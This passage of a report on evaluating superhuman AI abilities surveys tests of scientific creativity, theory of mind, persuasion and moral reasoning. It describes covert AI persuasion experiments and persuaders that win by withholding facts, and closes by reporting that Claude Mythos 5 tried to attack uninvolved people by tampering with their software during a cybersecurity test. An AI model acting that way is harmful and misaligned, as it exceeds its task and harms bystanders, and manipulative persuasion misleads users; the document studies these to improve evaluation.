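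Another approach is to disguise the discovery and give it to a modern model. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues turn landmark discoveries into puzzles that leave out the original technical terms. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) suggests how difficult a good disguise is. A small OpenAI model had to say which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the evidence. It was right 87% of the time with the original names, but 48% of the time, no better than guessing, when the researchers had replaced them.

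The exception was special relativity, which the model got right every time. It apparently recognised the expression (1 − *v*²)^(−1/2), which is characteristic of the theory whatever the symbols are called. A stronger model would probably recognise more discoveries this way.

Testers could avoid leaks altogether by inventing a universe with different laws, simulating experiments in it, and asking a system to find the laws. Any current model could take this test, and testers could measure its success rate across hundreds of such universes. But people would have written the laws, so the test might not require any concept that people lack.

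### The problem of hindsight

The choice of question can give away much of the answer. For example, asking for a new theory of gravity in 1911 reveals that the old one is wrong.

Physicists at the time could not be sure of that. Uranus had also strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted, and the cause turned out to be the gravity of an unknown planet, Neptune, which astronomers found in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also differed from the predictions, many sensibly looked for another planet, called Vulcan, which does not exist.

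The right interpretation of an experimental result may not be obvious. An 1887 experiment failed to detect the ether, a substance that physicists thought carried light waves. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* explains that Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects shorten as they move through it. Einstein's special relativity did not need the ether.

A fairer test would give the system a long list of puzzles from the period, including ones the old theory could solve, such as the irregular orbit of Uranus, and ask it which ones needed a new theory. Testers should also test the system on several discoveries, since one that found general relativity but failed on everything else might have been lucky or have seen leaked information about the theory.

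### New ideas in the 2026 proofs

Mathematicians can look for creativity in results AI has already produced. Epoch AI wrote in July that even the most impressive AI contributions to mathematics had so far applied known techniques. It said that developing a new theory to solve a problem would be a significant step forward, and that people could recognise such a theory only by studying the solution afterwards.

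The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture came three months later. According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse*, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. Her judgement is strong evidence that AI is no longer limited to known techniques, because few people were better placed to recognise an existing construction.

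But a new construction is not necessarily a new theory. In mathematics, a construction is an object built for a purpose, such as a network with unusual properties. It may solve only one problem, while a theory like calculus gives people a new way to think about thousands of them. Mathematicians may not know how widely useful a construction is until they try it on other problems.

Criticizing the AI proofs for using known techniques can also be unfair. Einstein did not invent the geometry he used in general relativity, and most human proofs also rely heavily on earlier methods. Nobody has measured what share of good human papers contain a new technique, so there is no baseline to compare the AI proofs against. Mathematicians could create one by grading the originality of human and AI proofs without knowing which were which.

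### Can creativity be measured separately?

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind left creativity out of their ten faculties and would instead test abilities that contribute to it, such as producing varied ideas, switching between ways of thinking, and solving problems. They point out that people commonly call something creative if it is novel and of high quality, but quality is subjective and depends on the field, especially when the work has entirely new features. Novelty and quality may also just be features of intelligent behaviour in general.

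Some evidence supports treating creativity as a separate ability. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues note that people who do well on the ten-word task also tend to do well on other creativity tests, and Zhuo and colleagues cite evidence that such tests predict real-life creative achievement. But people who do well on the ten-word task also tend to do well on analytical problems, as we would expect if creativity were partly general intelligence. These relationships were also found in people, and may not hold for a model that repeats itself so much that "microscope" appears in most of its lists.

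Quality and novelty still don't always go together. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the human experts on TasteVal, although the AI submissions seemed to contain no new components. A benchmark could report quality and novelty separately, even if neither is a pure measure of creativity.

Testers could score new concepts without relying on taste by measuring how much they simplify. Shalyt and colleagues suggest that compression might help people recognise an important AI discovery that they can't understand. In mathematics, testers could add a system's new definition to a library of formal proofs and see how much shorter the proofs become. If the definition and its basic properties took 500 lines but shortened 200 proofs by 30 lines each, the net saving would be 5,500 lines. The score could rise beyond anything people had achieved.

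*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that compression can't explain discoveries made with very little data, such as general relativity. In 1915 the theory replaced Newton's simple law of gravity with much harder mathematics and explained only a few extra observations, so a compression score might have ranked it low. Its value became clearer as physicists applied it to black holes and the expanding universe. Testers would therefore have to update an idea's score as people and AI systems found new uses for it.

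### The abstraction barrier

Zahavy also doubts that language models can have such ideas. Einstein described discovery as an intuitive jump from experience to basic principles, followed by logical deduction. Zahavy argues that models are rapidly mastering deduction but have no mechanism for the jump.

Genewein and colleagues discuss a similar hypothesis, which they call the abstraction barrier. Models learn mainly from text in which people have already turned the world into concepts such as "force" and "cause". Models may combine these concepts extremely well without being able to form new ones. If so, their rapid progress on benchmarks might slow once they have mastered what people already understand.

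Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation.

But no person from that time could have done so either. It took generations of people running experiments and building on each other's concepts. A fairer comparison would give a large group of AI systems laboratories and many years of simulated research. Genewein and colleagues accept that groups of systems might far exceed human level even if the barrier limits each one, but they expect experiments to slow such a group down, because it would have to check new concepts against the physical world.

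Systems that learn by trial and error also depend less on human concepts. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, became superhuman at Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. However, people gave it the rules and a clear way to tell who had won, which a scientist looking for a new theory does not have.

Researchers can test the hypothesis with models trained on old text. Levine and colleagues used models trained only on text from 1930 or earlier. They showed the models a few programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write new ones. The models' only correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. For example, one model changed a plus sign to a minus sign to turn a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it.

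This tests learning a new concept from examples, which is easier than inventing one. The models did much worse than similar models trained on the web, but they improved slowly and steadily with size. If that improvement continued at much larger sizes, it would be evidence against a fixed barrier, at least for learning concepts that others have already invented.

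## Social reasoning: from false-belief stories to real outcomes

Social reasoning is the ability to infer what others believe, want and will do, and to act on those inferences. It matters in negotiations and teams, where success depends on other people whose thoughts nobody can observe directly. It corresponds roughly to social cognition, one of the ten faculties that Burnell and colleagues propose to test. Existing tests range from questions about short stories to experiments on what people do after talking to an AI.

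### Stories about false beliefs

Psychologists call the ability to work out what others think "theory of mind". In a typical test item, Ann puts her keys in a drawer and goes out. While she is away, Bob moves them to a bag. Where will Ann look for them? The right answer is the drawer, because she doesn't know Bob moved them. Children can usually answer such questions by the age of four or five.

Testers can make the item harder by nesting one belief inside another. Suppose Ann secretly watched Bob through the window, and Carl later moved the keys to a coat pocket while Ann and Bob were out.

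- The keys are in the coat.
- Ann thinks they are in the bag.
- Bob thinks that Ann thinks they are in the drawer.

A question could ask what Carl thinks Bob thinks Ann thinks. Each extra layer makes the question harder, and the number of layers has no limit, so in principle the scale continues far beyond human ability.

In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) compared adults with models from 2023 and earlier on true-or-false statements about seven stories. They count the reader's own mind as a layer, so "Ann thinks the keys are in the bag" is second-order.

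| Order | GPT-4 | Majority of adults |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 96% |
| 3 | 95% | 93% |
| 4 | 73% | 82% |
| 5 | 82% | 98% |
| 6 | 93% | 82% |

GPT-4's lead at the sixth order could be due to chance, while the adults' lead at the fifth probably is not. The human column also overstates what a typical adult can do, because Street and colleagues counted a statement as answered correctly if most people who saw it got it right. Each version of a statement received about 50 answers. If each person had an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 93% of the time.

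Many deeply nested questions also have a shortcut. If Ann, Bob and Carl all watch the keys go into the bag and see each other watching, then Ann thinks Bob thinks Carl thinks the keys are in the bag. That one shared event is enough to answer a question about all three people's beliefs. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such shortcuts in earlier tests. In Hi-ToM, a widely used test, only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions needed a separate event for each layer of belief, and none of Street and colleagues' statements above the third order did.

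You et al. then wrote questions without this shortcut. Four leading models, including Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 73.5% on first-order questions and 20.0% on fourth-order questions when they answered directly. With reasoning switched on, they averaged about 60% on fourth-order questions. People got only about 9% of the fourth- and fifth-order questions right, but this was a small pilot with three stories that participants could not reread. They would surely have done better with the text and a pencil.

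So current models may already be ahead of unaided people on this scale, but it is doubtful how much that matters. A program that can follow fifty layers of belief is superhuman at bookkeeping, but diplomats don't need to follow that many. In the study by You and colleagues, models also turned each story into a list of who saw what, and an ordinary program worked out the answers from the list. This raised accuracy at the fourth order to 83%. When the researchers supplied correct lists for 90 of the questions, the program got all of them right.

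### Changed wording and unused knowledge

Models may also pass the classic stories because they have read so many of them. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) made small changes that should not trouble anyone who understands the story, such as making a container transparent so that a character could see what was inside. The models of the time failed. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) found that models often failed to make the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container knows what is in it.

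Newer models handle altered stories better. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5 and other reasoning models on new items with the same kinds of change. The models were nearly perfect on the classic stories and got most of the altered ones right, but almost all of them failed on two kinds of alteration. In one item, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is at school. The catch seems to be that the flower is never hidden, so Adu would see it on coming home. Claude treated this as a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest.

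Models can also correctly identify what someone believes but fail to use it to predict what that person will do. For example, if a shopper picks up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour, a tester can ask whether the shopper knows the milk is sour, and then whether the shopper will pay for it or complain. *SimpleToM* (2024) found that the leading models of its time did much better on the first kind of question than on the second. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) found the same gap in small open models. Llama-3.1-8B identified the character's state of mind 99.4% of the time but predicted the behaviour only 28.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing between the two options. It seems to have predicted what someone who knew the truth would do. Reminding the model of the character's state of mind raised the figure to 63.2%,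 which means much of the failure came from not applying what it had already worked out.

### Games and negotiations

A story question includes all the relevant information, but in a real conversation people have to find out what the other person thinks, usually by asking.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game built around this difference. A persuader wants a target to choose plan A from three plans, and can reveal facts about the plans. In the simplified version below, points show how much the target likes each plan.

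| Plan | Target's score at the start | Facts the target lacks | Score with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | one worth +1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | two worth +1 each | 2 |
| C | 1 | one worth −1 | 0 |

At first the target prefers C. If the persuader reveals everything, the target chooses B. To win, the persuader must reveal the facts about A and C and withhold those about B. Whether a fact counts for or against a plan depends on what the target cares about. In the harder version, the persuader must ask the target to find this out.

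When the target was a program that responded only to relevant facts, OpenAI's o3 did very well if it could see the target's values and knowledge, but no better than chance if it had to ask about them. People did moderately well in both versions. An earlier version of the game, in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), gave a similar result for o1-preview. These models are old, and newer ones may ask better questions.

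Moore and colleagues then replaced the program with human targets, and o3 persuaded them more often than human persuaders did. Its lead was clear only when it could see the target's state of mind. People respond to confidence, fluency and rhetoric, which the program ignored. A system can therefore be very good at influencing people without being good at finding out what they think.

Board and party games add rivals and hidden intentions. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once, so each has to guess which promises the others will keep. In Werewolf, a few players secretly work against the rest, who try to identify them and vote them out. The usual score is the share of games won, which has to be compared with the share that equally skilled players would win. Winning 30% of games would be poor in chess but excellent in Diplomacy, where seven equal players would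 each win at most one game in seven on average.

In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy against people and scored more than twice the human average. Diplomacy rewards both negotiation and good tactics on the board. Testers could separate the two skills by having the same players compete again with messages switched off. The drop in a player's results would measure how much that player gained by talking.

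Games between AI systems are cheaper to run, but like other contests they measure only relative strength, and success in them may not carry over to dealing with people. Suppose two players win if they separately choose the same one of ten cafés. Two copies of a model may always choose the same café and score 100%, but with a human partner the model would succeed only as often as people pick that café. In Werewolf, a model might catch AI liars by a turn of phrase that human liars don't use.

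Negotiations give a more informative score because testers can measure what each side gets. Suppose Kim and Lee have to divide a window desk and a parking space. The desk is worth 8 points to Kim and 2 to Lee, and the parking space is worth 2 to Kim and 8 to Lee. If they share both equally, each gets 5 points. If each finds out what the other wants, Kim can take the desk and Lee the parking space, and each gets 8. But if Kim bullies Lee into giving up both, Kim gets 10 and Lee gets nothing. A test that counted only Kim's points would rank bullying above the better deal, in which each gets 8.

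### AI against champion debaters

Researchers can also measure, without a game, whether a conversation changes what someone thinks or does. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison of AI with skilled people, based on 18,978 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

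The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw what it would have written in their place, and tried again.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
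|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI held to human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

The unrestricted AI moved opinion by about 14 points. The highest estimate for any single person, a coached debater, was 9.9 points. This scale can therefore still measure performance above that of the best humans in the study, though experienced politicians or negotiators might have done better than the debaters.

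The third row suggests that the unrestricted AI won by using many more words, and using them faster, rather than by understanding the listener more deeply. At human length and speed, the AI only tied with the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, and across all the groups the number of claims predicted persuasion very well. So the AI was about as good as an elite debater at using a given number of words.

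Hackenburg and colleagues also tested behaviour. Professional fundraisers, from a firm that had collected for Save the Children for years, and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, about three times as much. (The first version of the study, in June, put it at nearly three times.)

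Most of the change did not last. Among people the researchers reached again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a level too small to detect. When the donors got a new bonus after four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on donations.

### Persuasion in everyday use

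In these experiments, people were paid to have the conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) used the same kind of design to compare seven models, and found that they were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Such results show how persuasive a model can be once someone is talking to it, but not how often people would have such conversations without being paid.

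Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot to test covert persuasion. After 3,160 people had used it normally for four weeks, the researchers divided them into three groups. In one group, the chatbot spent eight weeks quietly arguing against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used a normal chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

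Eight weeks of covert argument shifted people's willingness to vote for the policy by 1 percentage point, which is within the margin of error. The single open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

This was partly because the covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw an argument about it. But even for those who did, Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect was only about a fifth as large as that of the open conversation. A passing mention typically took 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

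The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation minutes later, but measured the effect of some covert arguments weeks later. Among people who had given the chatbot a chance to argue in the last day, the effect of receiving an argument was about two-fifths that of the open conversation. This rough estimate suggests that the effect fading over time explains only part of the gap.

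The chatbot was also told to be restrained and to raise the subject at most once in a relevant conversation. A superhuman persuader might create its own opportunities to raise the subject without arousing suspicion. This experiment could detect such an ability, since today's result is near the bottom of the scale and leaves room to measure much higher scores.

### What a social genius would do

A 14-minute chat with a stranger doesn't test most of the abilities people admire in great leaders, peacemakers and novelists. Testers could score some of these abilities by their outcomes, as long as they compare many randomly assigned cases.

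**Leading a group.** Testers could form many small teams, give each several projects, and change the leader between projects. The leaders would include AI systems and people with strong records. If a team usually scores 60 and scores 70 under a particular leader, that leader gets credit for 10 points. One result means little, but an average over fifty teams would be informative. Testers should also check how each team does after its leader has gone, to see whether the leader improved the members or got a quick result by exhausting them.

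**Settling a long conflict.** A dispute that several mediators have failed to settle is the social equivalent of an open problem in mathematics. With the consent of both sides, a court or mediation service could randomly assign such disputes between neighbours, relatives or business partners to an AI or an experienced mediator. The score would be the share of cases in which an agreement still holds two years later. If the human mediators score 20% and the AI scores 40%, the test would need about 80 disputes in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Disputes between neighbours are common enough for this, but civil wars are not, and nobody would assign wars at random. Success with neighbours would be only indirect evidence of skill at ending wars.

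**Reading a culture** means knowing what will seem funny, rude or fair to people who grew up in it. Testers could write new situations, such as a guest refusing a second helping, and have an AI predict how people in a particular town will react. Outsiders who have studied the town and people who live there would also make predictions, and testers would then ask the townspeople for their reactions. An AI that predicted these reactions better than the townspeople's own neighbours did would have surpassed the best human standard available.

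### Scoring the other person's interests

A test of influence can reward manipulation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. Training a system to maximize its score on such a test would do little to reward truthfulness.

Moore and colleagues' game has the same problem. In the simplified version above, the persuader gets full marks for hiding the facts about plan B, which leaves the target with 1 point from plan A instead of 2 from plan B. Designers could also report the target's result as a percentage of what they would have had with all the facts. An honest adviser would lose the game but score 100% on this measure, compared with 50% for the persuader here.

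Outside a game, nobody knows the target's true score, but testers can use substitutes. For factual questions, they could randomly assign the AI to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. If it moves people 12 points towards the truth and 11 points towards the falsehood, its skill does listeners almost no good. A much larger shift towards the truth would mean its arguments work mainly when they are sound. Some models may refuse to argue for the falsehood, and testers should record refusals separately because they reflect a model's tendencies rather than its abilities.

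For choices that depend on a person's values, testers could tell participants afterwards which claims were false and what the persuader left out, then ask them to choose again. Testers would count only the changes of mind that remain after this second choice.

People's opinion of the persuader is also a useful measure. Users of Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, even though it had barely changed their minds. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) ask whether people regard political outreach by AI as legitimate at all, which a measure of changed opinions would miss. But people also go back to flatterers, so willingness to return is a poor measure by itself. Testers should ask again months later, once people have lived with the results of the advice.

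## Ethics: what it could mean to exceed human moral judgement

An AI that is very good at changing people's moral views may still have mistaken views itself, so testers need to measure its moral judgement directly. Tests of AI ethics score four different things, most of which lack a full answer key.

| What the test scores | Example | Is there an answer key? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting people's judgements | How many people in a country think it is wrong to read a partner's messages? | yes, a survey |
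| Reasoning well about a case | What should a doctor consider when a patient refuses treatment? | partly, because experts can list points that a good answer covers |
| Acting well | Does an AI agent respect the limits of its task? | only for clear rules and obvious harms |
| Improving on accepted moral views | Which common practice is seriously wrong, although almost everyone accepts it? | no |

*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers and found that most tested only whether models match human judgements. A system with a perfect score on such a test would reproduce the prevailing moral opinions, so in a society that accepted slavery, it would have to approve of slavery to get full marks.

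### Do people prefer an AI's moral reasoning?

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 286 American adults to compare ten pairs of short passages. Each pair explained why an act, such as robbing someone at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or was not wrong. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair and a philosophy student wrote the other. The participants did not yet know that an AI was involved.

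Participants rated GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, fair, rational and trustworthy than the student's, with no clear difference in compassion. They also agreed with GPT-4's passages more often, by about two of the ten pairs on average.

The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair. Participants identified it about 71% of the time, so GPT-4 failed the Turing test, perhaps partly because its answers were better.

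However, the human standard was low. The researchers had picked the best answers from a class of 68, but the students were beginners. Danica Dillion and colleagues made a harder comparison, between GPT-4o and the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They considered GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and equally nuanced.

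Both studies tested models that are very old, and current ones would probably do at least as well. But the ratings measure only which advice appeals to people. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes GPT-4's advantage to its style. Testers can reduce the influence of style by giving the AI a sample of the human's writing to imitate, as *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* did with one of Appiah's replies.

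Matching the style would not solve the deeper problem that raters tend to reward views they already hold. Someone whose moral views were a century ahead of their time would probably have done badly with 900 ordinary raters.

### Scoring the reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025) scores how a model reasons, regardless of what it concludes. For its 1,000 dilemmas, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging the answers. Each criterion has a weight from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for an essential point. An answer's score is, in effect, the share of the total weight it earns by including the good points and avoiding the bad ones.

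In one dilemma, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show that they care. Suppose there were only three criteria:

- mentions the friend's feelings (+2)
- weighs honesty against kindness (+3)
- recommends an insulting reply (−3)

An answer that mentions the friend's feelings and avoids the insult, but never weighs honesty against kindness, would earn 5 of the 8 points, or about 63%. An empty answer would earn 3 points for avoiding the insult. In the real benchmark, faults carry only about a tenth of the total weight, so an empty answer would score about 10%.

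The 2025 models satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 47.9% of those about logically weighing one consideration against another. Their scores had almost no correlation with their results in mathematics, programming or Humanity's Last Exam. Moral reasoning could be a separate skill, or the scores could depend on something else, such as the length of the response. Smaller models often beat larger ones from the same company, and *MoReBench* suggests that this is because they write out more of their reasoning.

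As a check, experts wrote high-quality arguments of about 500 words for 30 of the dilemmas. These averaged 0.53 out of 1, and arguments for the opposite conclusions averaged 0.55, so the benchmark does not seem to favour one side of a dilemma. The scores also show that a 500-word argument by an expert would normally fall far short of full marks.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the comparison between models and experts was unfair because the experts wrote lists of criteria while the models wrote essays, and a good essay leaves things out. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write lists too, and measured how much of the experts' content each list included.

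| Model | Score for its essay | Expert content in its list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

Points found only in the models' lists also outnumbered those found only in the experts' lists by 2.26 to 1. Under the original scoring, a model gets no credit for a good point that the experts missed. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the experts' criteria broke *MoReBench*'s own rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting those criteria raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

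These results show that models can produce most of the considerations that experts raise, but are weaker evidence of good judgement. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at listing the experts' points, so the list task barely distinguishes weak models from strong ones, though the essay scores separate them clearly. GPT-5.4 had the best ratio, 4.44, but this may reflect a bias towards its own output, because it also helped identify which points were unique to each side.

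### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In February 2026 Haas, May and colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, published a roadmap in *Nature* for better tests. They distinguish moral performance (giving appropriate answers) from moral competence (giving them because of the considerations that matter) (UAB Reporter, 2026). A model could perform well by repeating what it has read about famous dilemmas, then fail in an unfamiliar situation. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem.

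They recommend testing models on new cases they can't have read about, and making small changes to a case, some of which should affect the answer and some of which should not. For example, lying to your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party. The day of the week should make no difference. Testers should also vary the format, because some models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice.

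*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) found that the way a moral problem is presented strongly affects how well models reason about it. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* reports that GPT-4o beat people without training in ethics on four of five aspects of moral reasoning when the important facts were easy to see. When the researchers buried those facts among irrelevant details, several models did worse than people.

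### If an AI disagrees with the best ethicists

In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* describes an experiment in which two OpenAI models were asked 1,000 times whether to push him. GPT-4o never said yes. The reasoning model o1-mini said yes 40.1% of the time and no 19.4% of the time, and in most of the remaining cases it refused to answer. These results don't show whether more reasoning brought o1-mini closer to the right answer or took it further away.

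An answer key can't settle this, because ethicists disagree too. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their total consequences, may well approve of the push, while a follower of Kant would say it uses the man as a mere tool. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned medical ethics from one expert's answers but could not learn from two experts who disagreed.

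Suppose, though, that nearly all the best ethicists agree on something and an AI disagrees with them. Whether the AI could be ahead depends partly on what morality is. Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, much as claims about distant stars are. A realist could argue:

1. Some moral claims are true independently of what people think.
2. Even the best ethicists can be mistaken about them.
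3. Better reasoning makes a thinker more likely to find the truth.
4. An AI could reason better than any person.
5. Therefore, an AI that disagrees with the best ethicists could be right.

The second premise has strong historical support. Aristotle, one of the greatest ethicists, defended slavery. The third premise is the weakest. Reasoning starts from assumptions, and in ethics these are often intuitions about particular cases. If the intuitions are wrong, a better reasoner may only end up further from the truth. An AI that learned its intuitions from human writing could share our mistakes.

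Even if the argument works, it shows only that the AI *could* be right. Suppose that a question has a yes-or-no answer, the ethicists have a 5% chance of being wrong, and the AI has an independent 10% chance. If they disagree, the probability that the AI is right is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%.

If the AI were wrong only 1% of the time, the figure would be 84%. Whether a disagreement is more likely to be a mistake or a discovery therefore depends on how reliable the AI is. In mathematics, testers can estimate reliability from questions with known answers, but in ethics, the questions on which everyone agrees may be a poor guide to the ones that matter here.

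Other philosophers think that right and wrong depend on human attitudes. Their argument divides in two:

1. An act is wrong only if it conflicts with certain human attitudes.
2. Those are either the attitudes people have now or the ones they would have if they knew all the facts and thought carefully.
3. If current attitudes decide, an AI that rejects them is wrong by definition. It can beat ethicists only at describing what people care about.
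4. If reflective attitudes decide, an AI could be ahead by working out sooner than we do where reflection would lead.

Anyone making this argument also has to specify whose attitudes count. If careful reflection led two cultures to different conclusions, the same answer could be right for one and wrong for the other. Haas and colleagues suggest that we may need a global effort to develop separate tests for different cultures.

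A developer's limits on disagreement can also make it harder to discover that an AI's moral judgement exceeds ours. *Governing AI through character* notes that Anthropic's public texts allow Claude some open disagreement but class other kinds as misalignment. Developers have good safety reasons for this, since an AI with unusual moral views is at least as likely to be mistaken as enlightened. But if a model has learned to give only accepted answers, testers won't see any better answers it could have given.

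### Substitutes for an answer key

Testers can still look for signs of good moral judgement, such as consistency, without knowing the right answers. Two conflicting judgements about the same case can't both be right. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* calls consistency "an uncontroversial ethical requirement", and testers can check it by swapping the people in a story or rewording the question. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring moral competence by structural conditions like consistency instead of comparing models with people.

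But a system's moral judgements can be consistent and still be terrible. A system that always favoured the richer person would treat like cases alike. Testers also have to decide which cases are alike. Someone who thinks that animals matter as much as people will see a contradiction in treating them differently, where others see a sensible distinction.

A related test checks whether a system responds only to morally relevant facts. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) presents MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 cases to which the testers made morally irrelevant changes. Eight models often listed a different number of moral considerations after a change, but the content stayed much the same. However, Shaw and colleagues, cited by Zhu and Lazar, found that irrelevant emotional context could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%. A model may therefore identify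 the same considerations each time but weigh them differently.

This test is flawed because its list of morally relevant facts is itself a moral theory. Many Europeans in 1750 would have counted skin colour as relevant to how someone could be treated, and would have marked down a system that ignored it.

Testers could also check whether informed people accept a system's arguments after reflection. They might recruit people with very different moral views, give them the system's argument and the best replies to it, and ask for their opinion immediately and again six months later. Philosophers call the goal reflective equilibrium, a state in which someone has adjusted their general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) adds a useful step, challenging each part of a model's argument with critical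 questions to see whether it withstands them.

People might accept the argument only because the system is persuasive, though, so testers would again need to have the system defend the opposite conclusion to a second group. Even if the system argues honestly, the members of a panel can share a prejudice that they still hold after six months of thought.

### Could an AI have argued against slavery in 1750?

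A historical test would not rely on today's panel. Like the Einstein test for physics, it would use a model trained only on old text. For example, testers could train a model on writing from before 1750, describe the slave trade to it, and ask whether the trade was wrong and why.

To give a good answer, the system would have to recognise that a small minority had the better argument, but its answer would not have to be original. Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, had protested against slavery in 1688, and Montesquieu had ridiculed common justifications for it in 1748.

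But a system that always sided with dissenters would also get this right. Testers should therefore include minority views that most people still reject. Many 18th-century Quakers also condemned music and the theatre. A system that agreed with them about slavery but not about the theatre would show more judgement than one that agreed with them about everything. With 50 such disputes, testers could compare a system's score with the scores from always siding with the majority or the minority.

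Such a model would be even harder to build than one for the Einstein test, because much less writing survives from before 1750, and modern editions could leak later opinions into the training data.

The deeper objection is that the test would use present-day morality as its answer key. A system would lose marks where its views were better than ours, and might gain them for sharing our mistakes. If morality depends on the attitudes of each period, later views may not even be improvements. The test would still be worth running, because a method that identified the minority views of 1750, 1800 and 1850 that we now think right would deserve serious consideration when it identified one today.

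### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A judge can write brilliantly about honesty and still take bribes. An AI system could similarly do well on a written ethics exam and still act badly, because the exam measures capability (what the system can do when it tries) rather than propensity (what it tends to do).

An AI model can recognise that an action would harm people and still take it. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, by tampering with software they relied on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so it would have passed a written question about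 the attack. The paper found similar results in models from other companies.

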